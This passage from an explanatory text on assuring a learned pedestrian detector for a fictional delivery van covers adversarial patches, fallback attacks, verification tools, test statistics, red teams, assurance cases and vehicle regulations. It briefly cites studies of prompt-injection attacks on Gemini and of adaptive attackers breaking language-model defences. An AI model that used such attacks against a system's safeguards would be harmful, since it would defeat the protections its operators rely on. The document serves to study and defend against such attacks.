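Christensen and colleagues studied another way to contain a network's errors, using the example of ACAS X, a system that advises pilots on how to avoid other aircraft. The correct advice for each situation comes from a table that needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while a current flight computer may have 512 MB. A neural network can compress the table, but it gets some entries wrong. The researchers compared the network with the table at every entry and stored the correct advice for each error in a smaller table called a safety net. In flight, the software checks the safety net first and runs the network only if it finds nothing there.

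They built two such systems, each from several small networks.

| System | Inputs per network | Answers the networks get right | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal advice (HCAS), 40 networks | 53,792 | 99.65% | 4.76 MiB |
| Vertical advice (VCAS), 9 networks | 4,053,465 | 97.77% | 222.83 MiB |

Both systems give the right answer for every listed input, and a less accurate network would only need a larger safety net. They responded in under a tenth of a millisecond on a workstation, well within the one second ACAS X has for each update.

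The approach works only if engineers can list every input and know the right answer to each. Real distances and angles vary continuously, so the software rounds them to the nearest listed value, and the guarantee does not cover the situations in between. HCAS and VCAS are also simplified. HCAS gives both aircraft the same fixed speed, and Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full horizontal system would have about 1.2 billion inputs per network. A safety net also does not protect against spoofing, because it gives the right advice for the position the attacker has faked.

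The van's detector fails both conditions. There are about 10³⁰ possible black-and-white images of only 10 by 10 pixels, and nobody has a table of correct answers for street scenes. A learned controller that chose the braking force from distance and speed would meet both conditions, since steps of 0.1 m and 0.1 m/s give only about 25,000 inputs. But the formula for the recoverable set already fits on the van's computer, so the developers would gain nothing by compressing it.

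### When the fallback is the target

The main objection to all these designs is that an attacker can trigger the fallback on purpose. In *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022), Wan, Shen and colleagues searched three open-source driving planners for excessive caution and found nine flaws, seven of which could stop a vehicle permanently. Harmless objects beside the road could trigger the flaws. One planner added a 0.4 m margin to every obstacle, so boxes outside the lane could make it treat the lane as blocked. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), mirrors made a real automated vehicle travelling at 8 km/h stop for obstacles that did not exist. Requiring camera and lidar to agree would not rule this out, because *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) describes a false object that appears in both at once, though its experiments imitated the sensors' outputs instead of producing them physically. The problem is worse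 for a drone, since a forced landing can let the attacker capture it.

A vehicle that loses an input it relies on should seldom just keep driving. In *Human Driver Temperament and the Safety Impact of a C-V2X Denial-of-Service Flooding*, Bello, Comert and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker blocking the radio messages that tell vehicles when a traffic light is red. Vehicles whose fallback was to keep driving ran 1.7 times as many red lights as they did without the attack, while those that made a controlled stop showed no significant increase. The fallback would also have operated without an attacker, because message delivery fell from 61 to 26 per cent as more vehicles shared the channel.

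A better reply is to grade the fallback, so that weak evidence causes a mild response. The van's developers could use these steps:

| Condition | Response | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor reports a person beyond 13.7 m, the sensors disagree, or part of the road returns no laser pulses | Slow towards 20 km/h | Up to a minute more per kilometre |
| The van reaches the edge of the recoverable set and the sensors have not shown the path to be clear | Brake fully | A cardboard figure can stop the van |
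| The van has stood still for 30 seconds | Alert a remote operator, who decides within two minutes | Staff, and the operator's mistakes |

At 30 km/h the van would hit a woman who steps out 9 m ahead, but at 20 km/h it needs only 6.6 m to stop and could avoid her. When the van is far from the edge of the recoverable set (the states from which it can still stop in time), the sensors have time to check a report, so the van does not have to brake fully at the first detection. It must remember the report, though, and brake at the edge unless the lidar and camera have since shown a clear road. As the van slows, the edge moves closer to the reported obstacle, which gives the sensors more time.

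This reduces false alarms but does not eliminate them. If the detector's 36 false reports an hour are spread evenly over its 30 m range, about 20 of them now cause only a slight slowing, while about 16 fall within 13.7 m and still cause hard braking. The developers can limit how often this false hard braking occurs, provided that meeting the limit does not lengthen the stopping distance. They can also list scenes in which the van must keep moving, such as boxes on the pavement, and treat any stop in those scenes as a defect.

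The remote operator is a weaker safeguard than it appears in the table. Wan and colleagues describe a Waymo car that got stuck beside traffic cones and called for remote help twice. The help made things worse, and a road crew had to come out, which delayed the trip by more than ten minutes. An attacker who wants to stop the van can also put the cardboard figure back after the operator has sent the van on.

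## Testing whether the requirements are met

The van's developers run the cheapest tests first, because an early failure saves them the cost of the later stages. The order also affects how reliable the later results are. If anyone can swap the weights file, a month of track testing with the approved weights is poor evidence of how the vans will behave on the street.

| Stage | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
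|---|---|---|
| Pipeline and access controls | R2 to R6, on data records, labels, updates, camera frames and recordings | Damage that someone did before the records began |
| Model under digital attack | R7, on processing time, and whether a model is too weak to go further | Whether a printed sheet works through a real camera |
| Simulation | Whether the planner and the fallback react correctly to missing or false detections | How real sensors respond to print, weather and laser light |
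| Closed track | R1, on hiding a pedestrian, and the lidar's limit of 1 failure in 1,400 | Attacks that nobody tried |
| Independent red team | Whether the threat list and the requirements have gaps | How often an attack succeeds |

### From the access controls to the track

Most tests of R2 to R6 are pass-or-fail, and one failure sends the design back for revision. These tests cannot reveal a backdoor that came with the supplier's network. To find out whether their other checks would detect one, the developers can ask a tester to plant a backdoor in a copy of the training data, run the usual process on it, and then destroy the resulting model.

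In a digital attack, testers alter image files rather than the physical scene. Overnight, they can paste thousands of patterns into recordings of a vehicle approaching a pedestrian, then print only the most effective ones. If a pasted pattern hides the pedestrian from the model in most recordings, the developers can reject the model without renting a test track.

Testers should run these attacks on the van's own computer. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, distinguish the network that developers trained from the network installed on the target hardware, which may calculate with less precise numbers. They give conditions under which test results for one also apply to the other. In the simplest case, the installed network's error stays within the allowed maximum, R, if the trained network's error on the test data never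 exceeds R − ε and the two networks' outputs never differ by more than ε.

This saves aircraft makers from repeating every test, but the guarantee covers only the data they compared. An attack often leaves the detector's confidence close to the threshold for reporting a pedestrian, where a tiny difference in arithmetic can change the result. If the threshold is 0.5, a detector that outputs 0.505 on the developers' workstation and 0.495 on the van will report the pedestrian in testing but miss her on the road.

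In simulation, testers can give the planner an empty list of detections and run thousands of approaches with the lidar partly blinded. They can check that the van brakes when it reaches the edge of the recoverable set and look for conditions worth testing on the track, such as low sun. But a simulator may draw a printed sheet quite differently from how the camera would record it. Before relying on the simulator, the developers should repeat some of the track approaches in it and compare the results.

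On the track, the van drives towards a soft dummy. Testers need to repeat the run with the attack sheet, with a blank sheet of the same size, and with no sheet. The blank sheet shows whether the pattern matters or any large white object would have the same effect. Without these controls, testers could mistake a poor detector for a successful attack, as the lidar results for the Hesai AT128 illustrated.

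### Testers who know the defence

Suppose the developers add a filter that smooths high-contrast patterns before the image reaches the detector, and the published attack sheets stop working. An adaptive tester knows about the filter and designs a new sheet that still works after smoothing. Under R1, the attacker has a month, which is enough time to notice that the old sheets fail and try something else, so the developers should rely on the adaptive tester's result.

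*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) summarises a long series of failed defences. Carlini and Wagner showed that adaptive attackers could evade ten proposed methods of detecting manipulated images. Another team examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. A gradient shows how a small change to each pixel would alter the network's output, and many attacks follow it to find an effective change. Obfuscating the gradient, for example by rounding pixel values, makes it useless to the attacker but doesn't remove the weakness. The team got around all seven. A third team tested thirteen defences dating from 2018 to 2020 and broke them all.

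Carlini and colleagues responded in 2019 with a checklist, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes. Testers who follow it adapt their attacks to the defence, use several kinds of attack, and check that each has converged, meaning that more computing time no longer improves it. AutoAttack, a popular tool, combines four attacks of different kinds and checks convergence automatically. It is a useful minimum for comparing models, but its settings stay the same for every defence. Researchers also normally use it with small changes to every pixel, so a good AutoAttack score is little evidence that a model resists an attack using a printed sheet.

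Adaptive attacks do not always do better than fixed ones. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a study of a language model, the fixed version was more successful in 8 of 24 combinations of attack and defence. The van's testers should therefore try both. They should also try sheets designed on a public network, as R1's attacker would. If those work better than sheets designed with the detector's own weights, the attack that uses the weights is flawed, and its low success rate is not evidence that the detector is robust.

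In 2025 and 2026, strong testing methods existed, but many developers did not use them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attackers fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences for language models, and argues that testing in that field is worse than it was in image recognition a decade earlier.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* reports that, for images, adversarial training has held up best in adaptive tests. Developers generate attacked images during training and teach the network to classify them correctly. The method scales poorly to large models and reduces accuracy on ordinary images, and its protection does not extend to kinds of attack left out of the training. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a benchmark of 16 models, nine attacks and 20 attack strengths, on which accuracy under the worst attack fell below random guessing. A detector trained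 to withstand faint noise may therefore still fail R1.

### What a proof about a network covers

Testers can show only that they found no successful attack. Formal verification attempts to prove that none exists within a stated set of inputs. The set usually contains every image x whose pixel values each differ from those of one image x₀ by at most ε, so that |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i. A verification tool then tries to prove that the network gives the right answer for every image in the set.

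Nobody can run the network on all these images, so the tool calculates the range of values each neuron can take, layer by layer, up to the output. The calculated ranges are often too wide. Suppose two neurons a and b both equal the input x, which lies between 0 and 1, and the output is a − b. The output is always 0, but a tool that uses only the two ranges calculates −1 to 1. If it splits the range of x in half and treats each half separately, it gets −0.5 to 0.5. The best tools use tighter bounds and split repeatedly until they find a proof or a counterexample, or run out of time.

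An annual competition runs the tools on a shared set of problems. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table gives its results for some of the networks.

| Network | Size | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
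|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, advice for avoiding aircraft collisions | 5 inputs, 13,000 parameters | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million parameters | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Simplified YOLO object detector | Images of 52 × 52 pixels | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Road-sign classifiers with mostly two-valued weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Indoor object classifiers under camera movement | 0.5 to 7.4 million parameters | 93 | 6 | 1 |

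The ACAS Xu problems originally took from seconds to days to solve, and some runs never finished. Several tools now solve all of them within a limit of about two minutes each. A network's large size no longer rules out a proof, since the winner proved every VGG-16 problem. But there are only 18 of those problems, and some allow only a single pixel to change. The tools did far worse on the much smaller sign classifiers, where each pixel value could change by 1 to 15.

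The YOLO result is the most similar to the van's case. The tool proved that at least one box still identified the same object after any permitted change to the image. However, the benchmark replaced the main part of the detector with a much smaller network to make verification easier. Such proofs can also cover very little physical change. For the indoor classifiers, they cover camera movements on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, while the van moves about 83,000 times as far between two frames.

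Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a tool proves that no permitted change alters the answer. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, one network trained for this purpose classified 83.5 per cent correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0 per cent for changes of up to 2 on the usual 0-to-255 pixel scale. For another network and changes of up to 8, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. Guaranteeing correct answers under larger changes therefore lowers ordinary accuracy, and a pedestrian detector with such losses would be unsafe even without an attack.

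Verification tools also have bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and even the winner gave one. On 50 problems involving adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 34 and two other tools each reported counterexamples for 17, so they must have disagreed on at least one. The organisers penalised no tool for this. To allow for rounding, their rules accept a counterexample whose output misses the condition by up to 0.0001, but don't count it against a tool that reports a proof. The developers should run a second tool on any proof they intend to rely on, and keep a margin larger than the rounding error.

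### Printed patterns need a different proof

Suppose a tool proves that the detector finds a woman in a dark coat in one recorded image, even when each pixel changes by up to 8 brightness levels. If she then puts on a coat with a white pattern, pixels in the pattern go from about 30 to about 220, a change of 190, so the proof does not cover the new image. Allowing changes of 190 in every pixel would not help, because the allowed images would include some in which the woman has effectively disappeared, and no detector could pass. Later frames will also differ from the recorded image in many more ways than small changes in brightness.

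A more suitable proof allows any change, but only within a patch of limited size. *ObjectSeeker* (2022) describes how to obtain one for object detectors. The software draws vertical and horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it blanks out everything on one side and runs an ordinary detector on the remaining part. Wherever the patch is, some of these parts do not contain it. If the detector finds the pedestrian in such a part for every possible position of the patch, no pattern can hide her, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. A pattern on her coat is harder to defend against than a sheet beside her, because blanking it out also removes part of her. The detector then has to recognise her from her head and shoulders, or from her legs.

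The attacker can still exceed the assumed patch size. According to *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025), researchers commonly assume a patch that covers about 2 per cent of the image. If the van's camera has a field of view of 60 by 47 degrees, it captures an area of about d² square metres at a distance of d metres. R1's 2 m² sheet therefore fills 2 per cent of the image at 10 m, but 8 per cent at 5 m. An attacker can hang the sheet on a lamp post that the van passes long before reaching the pedestrian.

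The guarantees are also still weak. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) is a defence for networks that list the objects in an image without locating them. On everyday photographs, at the setting where it was guaranteed to find half the objects despite a patch, its certified precision was 56 per cent, so up to 44 per cent of the objects it reported might not be there. That is too many false alarms for a brake. However, this recall is more useful than it seems, because the van needs only one detection in 20 frames. One certified frame would guarantee that no patch of the assumed size could hide the pedestrian for the whole approach. The developers could count how many recorded approaches contain at least one certified frame.

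Some defences guarantee only a warning, which is weaker than guaranteeing the right answer. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports that such defences frequently use their fallback, which would make the van slow down often.

### Proofs for learned controllers

A learned controller's output affects its next input, so checking one output at a time is not enough. Reachability analysis examines the controller and the machine together over a series of steps. The analyst chooses a set of starting states, and a tool calculates a set that contains every state the machine could reach one step later. The tool then repeats the calculation from each new set. If none of the sets contains a dangerous state, the machine cannot reach one from the starting states within the time analysed.

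Suppose the developers trained a controller to choose the braking force from the van's speed and its distance to a person. The analysis might start with distances of 20 to 21 m and speeds of 8.0 to 8.4 m/s. The tool finds that the controller brakes at between 3 and 4 m/s² for every state in this range. A tenth of a second later, the speed must lie between 7.6 and 8.1 m/s and the distance between 19.2 and 20.2 m. The tool repeats this calculation until the van has stopped in every case or the range includes a collision.

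Each step adds some error, because the ranges of distance and speed together include combinations that cannot occur. After many steps, the set may include a collision that the real van could never have. The result is then inconclusive, and the analyst has to start with smaller sets or use shapes that fit better. CORA and NNV, two of the tools in the competition, can analyse closed loops and use such shapes.

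The method can account for some attackers. If an attacker can shift the measured distance by up to 2 m, the tool considers every distance from 18 to 23 m that the controller might receive and calculates the worst outcome. The proof covers every attack within that limit, including ones nobody has thought of. It does not cover an attacker who removes the person from the measurements.

The competition included related verification problems for learned controllers. α,β-CROWN proved 68 stability properties of a simplified drone that moves in two dimensions and refuted 12 others. The benchmark replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network that approximates them, so a proof applies to the real drone only if the approximation error is small enough.

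Cameras make closed-loop proofs much harder because each image has thousands of pixels. One benchmark for a taxiing aircraft avoids this by adding a second network that generates the camera image from four inputs: the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers describing the surroundings. With only these inputs to consider, α,β-CROWN proved 59 of 60 properties. But the proofs cover only images that the second network can generate, so they don't cover an attacker placing a sheet beside the taxiway unless the network can generate images of that sheet.

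### How many approaches are enough

R1 allows the best sheet to succeed in at most 1 approach in 100 and requires 95 per cent confidence. If the true success rate were 1 per cent, the probability of no successes in n independent approaches would be 0.99ⁿ. This first falls below 5 per cent at n = 299, so after 299 approaches without a success, the testers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is under 1 per cent.

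If they want to allow one success, they need the smallest n for which

0.99ⁿ + n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05,

which is 473. The larger test costs more but gives a good detector a better chance of passing:

| True success rate of the sheet | Passes 299 approaches with no success | Passes 473 approaches with at most one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 32% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 92% |

Even a detector twice as good as R1 requires will usually fail the shorter test, so developers need either a model far better than the limit or a lot of track time.

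The testers have to choose between the two tests before they start. If they plan 299 approaches, see one success and then continue to 473, a sheet with a true success rate of 1 per cent passes 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent. They also have to choose the sheet in separate trials, because the results that led them to choose it may partly be luck.

R1 applies separately to daylight and street lighting, so the shorter test takes 598 approaches, or about 40 hours of driving at four minutes each. The lidar's limit is stricter, at 1 failure in 1,400 approaches in which the detector has failed. Testers can create these conditions by leaving the sheet in place and blocking the detector's output. They then need 4,193 approaches without a lidar failure, which takes about 35 eight-hour days. Testing the combined limit of 1 in 140,000 directly would take more than 419,000 approaches.

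The frames of one approach are not independent trials, because the detector's misses occur in consecutive frames. Fifteen approaches of 20 frames each therefore count as 15 trials, not 300. If the sheet succeeds in none of them, the test supports only the claim that it succeeds in fewer than about 18 per cent of approaches.

Approaches may not be independent. If the testers drive them in batches of ten, and conditions are so similar that a whole batch always gives the same result, 299 approaches count as only about 30 independent ones. The testers can then claim only that the failure rate is under about 10 per cent, rather than under 1 per cent. Varying the time of day, clothing and position of the sheet makes the results more independent and the testers less likely to miss a combination that always fails.

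The confidence level accounts for chance variation between approaches but not for the attacker's skill. An attacker may make a sheet that the testers did not think of and that succeeds every time. The testers would not discover this by running more approaches with their own sheets.

### Covering the operational design domain

Testers must also show that the test data cover the whole ODD. EASA expects this coverage but gives no procedure for demonstrating it. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes one. Engineers combine similar parameters and identify which ones depend on each other. They remove combinations that are impossible or irrelevant to safety, then divide the range of each remaining parameter into intervals, or bins. Coverage is complete when every remaining combination of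 bins contains at least one test. The software lists any empty combinations, and the engineers add tests for them.

The procedure was applied to VerticalCAS, which advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. When two aircraft are seconds from their closest point, for example, only small differences in altitude can lead to a collision, so engineers can leave out large differences. The procedure reduced the number of combinations by about 60 per cent.

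For the van, there are 216 combinations of two kinds of lighting, two road surfaces, two pedestrian heights, and three levels each of clothing brightness, background clutter and sideways position. One approach in each combination would give complete coverage, but a single failure-free approach supports only the claim that the failure rate in that combination is below 95 per cent. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that covering a bin is necessary for correct behaviour but does not guarantee it.

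Coverage of normal conditions also provides no evidence about attacks. An attacker's sheet can appear beside an adult in daylight on a dry road, a combination the testers have already covered. They could add "sheet present" as a parameter, but testing one harmless sheet would count as covering it, while an attacker would choose a sheet that works. The procedure also lets engineers leave out very unlikely combinations if the authority agrees, which is reasonable only for accidents because attackers can create such combinations deliberately.

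Test data should also contain conditions in realistic proportions. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, measure this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

where P is the share of each condition in the ODD and Q its share in the test data. They had also tried the chi-squared test, a standard check of whether data fit a distribution, but found it unsuitable for large data sets. A value of 0 means a perfect match, and they suggest treating anything below 0.05 as excellent and 0.5 or more as a failure. If the van does 70 per cent of its driving in daylight and the test data contain 90 per cent, D is about 0.15, on the border between good and moderate.

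The developers need a separate set of attack tests because a realistic sample may contain too few attacks, or none. If one approach in a million involves an attack, a representative set of 10,000 approaches has a 99 per cent chance of containing none.

### The red team

A red team plays the attacker. Its members start from the three security goals instead of the written requirements, because their job is to find what the requirements leave out. They might try attacks that no earlier stage would have tried, such as phoning the remote operator, pretending to be the police and asking for the van to drive on. They might also make the van brake hard repeatedly near a chosen poster, hoping that the saved images end up in the training data.

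The team's members should not have worked on the van. Someone outside the project should decide what they may attack and receive their report. Otherwise the project manager can exclude the update server from the test because it is not ready. The team works on a closed site with dummies and the company's own vans. The developers should give the team the design documents, since a real attacker may have years to work out what the team has to learn in weeks. To test R1 fairly, at least one member should also work for a month with only the knowledge that R1 allows.

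If the red team succeeds even once, the goal is not yet met, and the developers add the method to their threat list. A failure is harder to interpret, because it may mean that the van is secure or that the team was short of time or ideas. The developers should therefore ask for a record of everything the team tried and how long it spent on each attempt.

### Signs of a weak test report

Several faults are visible to a reader who has never seen the van:

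- The report gives one success rate for all sheets together. If nine useless sheets and one that works in 10 per cent of approaches each have the same number of trials, the average is 1 per cent.
- The testers designed their attacks against the detector before the developers added the defence.
- A larger sheet works no better than a small one. The attack has probably stopped improving for a technical reason, such as a useless gradient.
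- There are no approaches without an attack, so nobody can tell how much the attack contributed.
- The report describes the test that passed but not the ones before it. If the developers test ten versions of a detector that only just misses R1's limit, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent.
- The testers left out approaches because of "sensor problems". A sensor problem may be what a successful attack looks like.
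- The report calls the detector "certified" or "verified" without stating which changes to the image the proof allows.
- The version number of the tested weights is missing, or differs from the version on the vans.

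## Making the case and getting approval

The van's developers now have test reports, signed data records and design documents, but no single document shows that the van is fit to drive on the street. The developers therefore write an assurance case, which explains how the evidence supports a claim about the whole van. The licensing authority reads the assurance case before deciding whether to let the van drive.

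### A short case for the van

An assurance case starts from a top claim and splits it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. It also lists the assumptions behind the argument and any doubts that remain. The case below covers only the first security goal, on collisions. The van and the test results are fictional.

- Top claim: an attacker of the stated classes can make the van hit a person whom it would otherwise have avoided in at most 1 approach in 140,000.
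- Argument: the threat list contains five routes to such a collision, and the van withstands each of them.
  - Changed scene: the detector fails in at most 1 approach in 100, and the lidar and brake fail in at most 1 in 1,400 of those. Evidence: 299 approaches in each kind of lighting in which the best sheet never succeeded, and 4,193 approaches without a lidar failure.
  - Poisoned images or labels: the pipeline rejects unrecorded changes. Evidence: the tests of R2 and R3, and a trial in which the developers' checks found a backdoor that a tester had planted.
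  - Replaced weights: the van refuses to install them. Evidence: the tests of R4.
  - Forged camera frames: the detector never receives them. Evidence: the tests of R5.
  - Frames that take too long to process: the van starts its fallback. Evidence: the tests of R7.
- Assumptions: an attacker's sheet is no larger than 2 m², someone removes it within a week, and the supplier's network contained no backdoor when it arrived.
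- Open doubt: a single object might deceive the camera and the lidar together.

A reviewer should first check whether the argument's five branches cover enough of the threats. Like the developers' attack tree, the argument leaves out attacks on the planner and the brakes, so the top claim could be false even if all five branches are sound. The developers need another claim, that the threat list is complete enough. They can support it with their record of the STRIDE categories they checked and with the estimate, from two teams' separate lists, of how many threats both teams missed.

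The developers can also claim only about 90 per cent confidence in the figure of 1 in 140,000, compared with 95 per cent for each test behind it. The figure depends on two tests in each kind of lighting, and each test has up to a 5 per cent chance of passing a van that exceeds the limit, so the chance that at least one gives a wrong pass is up to 10 per cent. To restore 95 per cent confidence in the figure, they could run each test at 97.5 per cent, which takes 368 approaches in each kind of lighting instead of 299, and 5,163 for the lidar instead of 4,193.

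Each assumption needs a named person who is responsible for it. The limit of 1 in 140,000 is based on a hostile sheet staying up for a week. If it stays up for 30 days, the chance of a collision rises from 1 in 100 to about 4 in 100. To support the one-week assumption, someone at the operator has to make sure that drivers of other vehicles, street cleaners or the van's own cameras report suspicious sheets. The assumption about the supplier's network also needs a named person.

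The developers can deal with the open doubt by driving the van at objects built to deceive both sensors. They can also lower the van's speed where such an object would be most dangerous. If they do neither, the doubt stays in the case so that the authority can decide whether to accept it, because deleting it would make the case look stronger without making the van safer.

### AMLAS, and why safety cases need security

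AMLAS, the University of York's method from 2021, covers the part of an assurance case that concerns a learned component. Developers work through six stages, producing specified evidence at each and fitting it into a ready-made argument pattern. They return to an earlier stage when a later one exposes a problem. The method deals with safety, so the right-hand column adds what the van's developers would have to argue about an attacker.

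| AMLAS stage | What developers argue for safety | What an attacker adds for the van |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The detector's role on the van and its operating conditions are clear | Who might interfere, and with what access |
| Requirements | Meeting the detector's requirements is enough for its share of the van's safety | The attacker class and permitted changes in R1 |
| Data | The data suit the requirements | The origin of every image, and who has handled it |
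| Model learning | Training produced a model that meets the requirements | The training code and the supplier's network are trustworthy |
| Verification | The model also meets them on data that its developers did not see | Testers adapted their attacks to the defences |
| Deployment | The model still meets them once installed on the van | Nobody can replace the weights or forge the frames |

The safety case itself has to cover security, and a separate security document would not be enough, because safety arguments often depend on things an attacker can change. If the van's safety case accepts the risk of a confusing advertisement because such advertisements are rare, the argument fails as soon as someone puts one up on purpose. An attacker could also invalidate the claim that two sensors fail independently, or that the van runs the software that was tested. Bloomfield and colleagues call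 the remedy security-informed safety, in which whoever writes a safety case checks whether an attack would break each claim.

A practical argument against merging the safety and security cases completely is that the single document would need frequent revision, and engineers with no training in attacks would have to review it each time. A measurement of the van's braking distance stays valid until the brakes wear or the design changes, but someone can publish a new attack overnight. The van's developers can keep two cases, provided that each safety claim an attacker could break refers to a claim in the security case. An engineer who weakens the security claim then knows which safety claim to re-examine.

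### Confirmation bias and independent challenge

People who write an assurance case usually want the authority to approve the system, and they look for evidence that will persuade it. Leveson raised this objection in a 2011 essay on safety cases in certification, arguing that engineers who set out to show that a system is safe will notice what supports that conclusion and overlook what contradicts it. She argued that they should look for ways the system is unsafe.

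The history of the RAF's Nimrod aircraft supports her. One caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The inquiry found that the people responsible for its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for decades.

The bias is harder to detect in attack testing, because a tester who gives up early and one who faces a robust detector will both record no successful attack.

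The usual response is to have someone independent challenge the case. For the van, the challenger would receive the argument and all the results, including those of failed tests and abandoned models, and write the strongest argument they can that an attacker can make the van hit someone. The developers have to answer each point with evidence or a design change, or leave it in the case as an open doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby call such points defeaters and recommend that developers look for them from the start.

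Independent challenge helps only if the challenger is free to find problems. Manufacturers usually choose and pay their own assessors, and an assessor who finds too many problems may not get the next contract. An expert in braking systems may also not know how to make an attack sheet. The authority could reduce both problems by choosing the challenger from a list and asking how many days the challenger spent trying to break the detector. The reply to Leveson is based more on experience than on experiments, but the alternative, a checklist, invites the same bias in whoever fills it in.

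### What the road standards require

UN Regulation 155 governs the cybersecurity of vehicles in more than 60 countries, including the EU's members, the UK, Japan and South Korea. An authority first certifies the manufacturer's cybersecurity management system, which means its procedures for finding, rating and treating risks and for monitoring vehicles in use. The manufacturer then applies for approval of a vehicle type, for which it must assess the risks to that type, protect the vehicle against them and test the protection.

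The authority, or a testing company acting for it, checks a sample of these protections on a real vehicle, concentrating on risks that the manufacturer rated high. If the van's developers had judged that the printed-pattern attack would take an expert six months, its risk would have been 2, and the sample might not have included protections against it. The regulation's list of threats covers tampering with what a sensor measures, but its example is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor.

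ISO/SAE 21434 describes how a manufacturer can do this work. It requires a TARA, security requirements with tests, and a cybersecurity case to justify the result. How independent the assessment has to be depends on the risk. The standard is voluntary, but manufacturers commonly use it to prepare for Regulation 155. It sets no limit on how often an attack may succeed, so developers have to set a number like the one in R1 themselves.

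ISO/PAS 8800 covers the learned component itself. Developers have to derive safety requirements for it, manage its data through a separate data life cycle, and write an assurance argument. Its scope excludes deliberate attack, so a team could follow it perfectly and have an excellent argument that the component is safe in fog, but no argument that it is safe against a poster designed to fool it.

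UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the whole autonomous product. It has long lists of topics the case must address, and developers must justify leaving any out. Security is one of the topics, but developers take the detailed methods from elsewhere. The standard also requires independent assessment. It sets no pass mark, so the quality of the result depends heavily on how well the assessor judges the argument.

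### What a process certificate covers

Tensor (2026), an American developer of driverless cars, announced on 28 September that its cybersecurity management system had been certified to ISO/SAE 21434. The testing company Applus+ IDIADA audited the system and reported no non-conformities. The audit covered the company's procedures for risk assessment, software updates, suppliers, production and the monitoring of vehicles on the road.

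According to the announcement, the audit also covered penetration testing, fuzz testing (feeding software malformed inputs), tests of communication security and code analysis. These methods find weaknesses in conventional software. The announcement doesn't mention any test of whether a printed pattern or a laser can deceive the car's perception. Tensor describes the certificate as a foundation for approval under Regulation 155, but the announcement doesn't claim that the cars have that approval.

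A manufacturer can follow a sound process and still produce a weak detector. Suppose two of them list the printed pattern as a threat, rate it, test it and file the result. One finds that the pattern hides a pedestrian in 1 approach in 1,000. The other finds that it does so in 1 approach in 2 and decides to retain the risk, which the standard allows. An auditor checking whether each company followed its procedure could pass both. The auditor might object to the second company's reasoning, but the standard sets no numerical limit that would justify overruling it.

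The certificate is better evidence for R2 to R6 than for R1. R2 to R6 concern records, access rights, updates and recordings, and a company that handles these carelessly would probably fail an audit. For R1, the authority needs the track results for the exact version of the weights on the vans.

### The UN rules on automated driving

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules are meant to provide common safety requirements and a shared method of validation, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

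The forum adopted two sets of rules. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. According to GlobalAutoRegs, which publishes regulatory documents, it covers passenger and goods vehicles of all sizes and some light vehicles, so it applies to the delivery van. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which also covers countries such as the United States that have no such approval system. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that drafting the Global Technical Regulation took about ten years.

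Regulation 185 was not yet in force in October 2026. The United Nations (2026) has sent the text to the member countries, which have six months from the notification to object, so the regulation cannot apply before the last days of December. It will take effect for those that neither object nor decline to apply it.

Manufacturers will have to submit a safety case and run a safety management system for the whole life of the vehicle. S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* adds that they must test by credible methods, such as simulation and track driving. Sidley explains that the global regulation's drafters chose a safety case over a single performance figure for every vehicle. A fixed figure would be easier to check, but no single figure would suit both a delivery van at 30 km/h and a lorry on a motorway. With a safety case, developers propose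 their own thresholds, which an authority without its own experts may find hard to dispute.

The van's printed sheet could go unexamined in both approvals. The official who reviews the safety case may assume that Regulation 155 covers attacks, while the cybersecurity assessor may assume that the safety case covers a missed pedestrian. The developers should state in both applications which document contains the results for R1. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework and warns against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

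### Aircraft: EASA's concept paper

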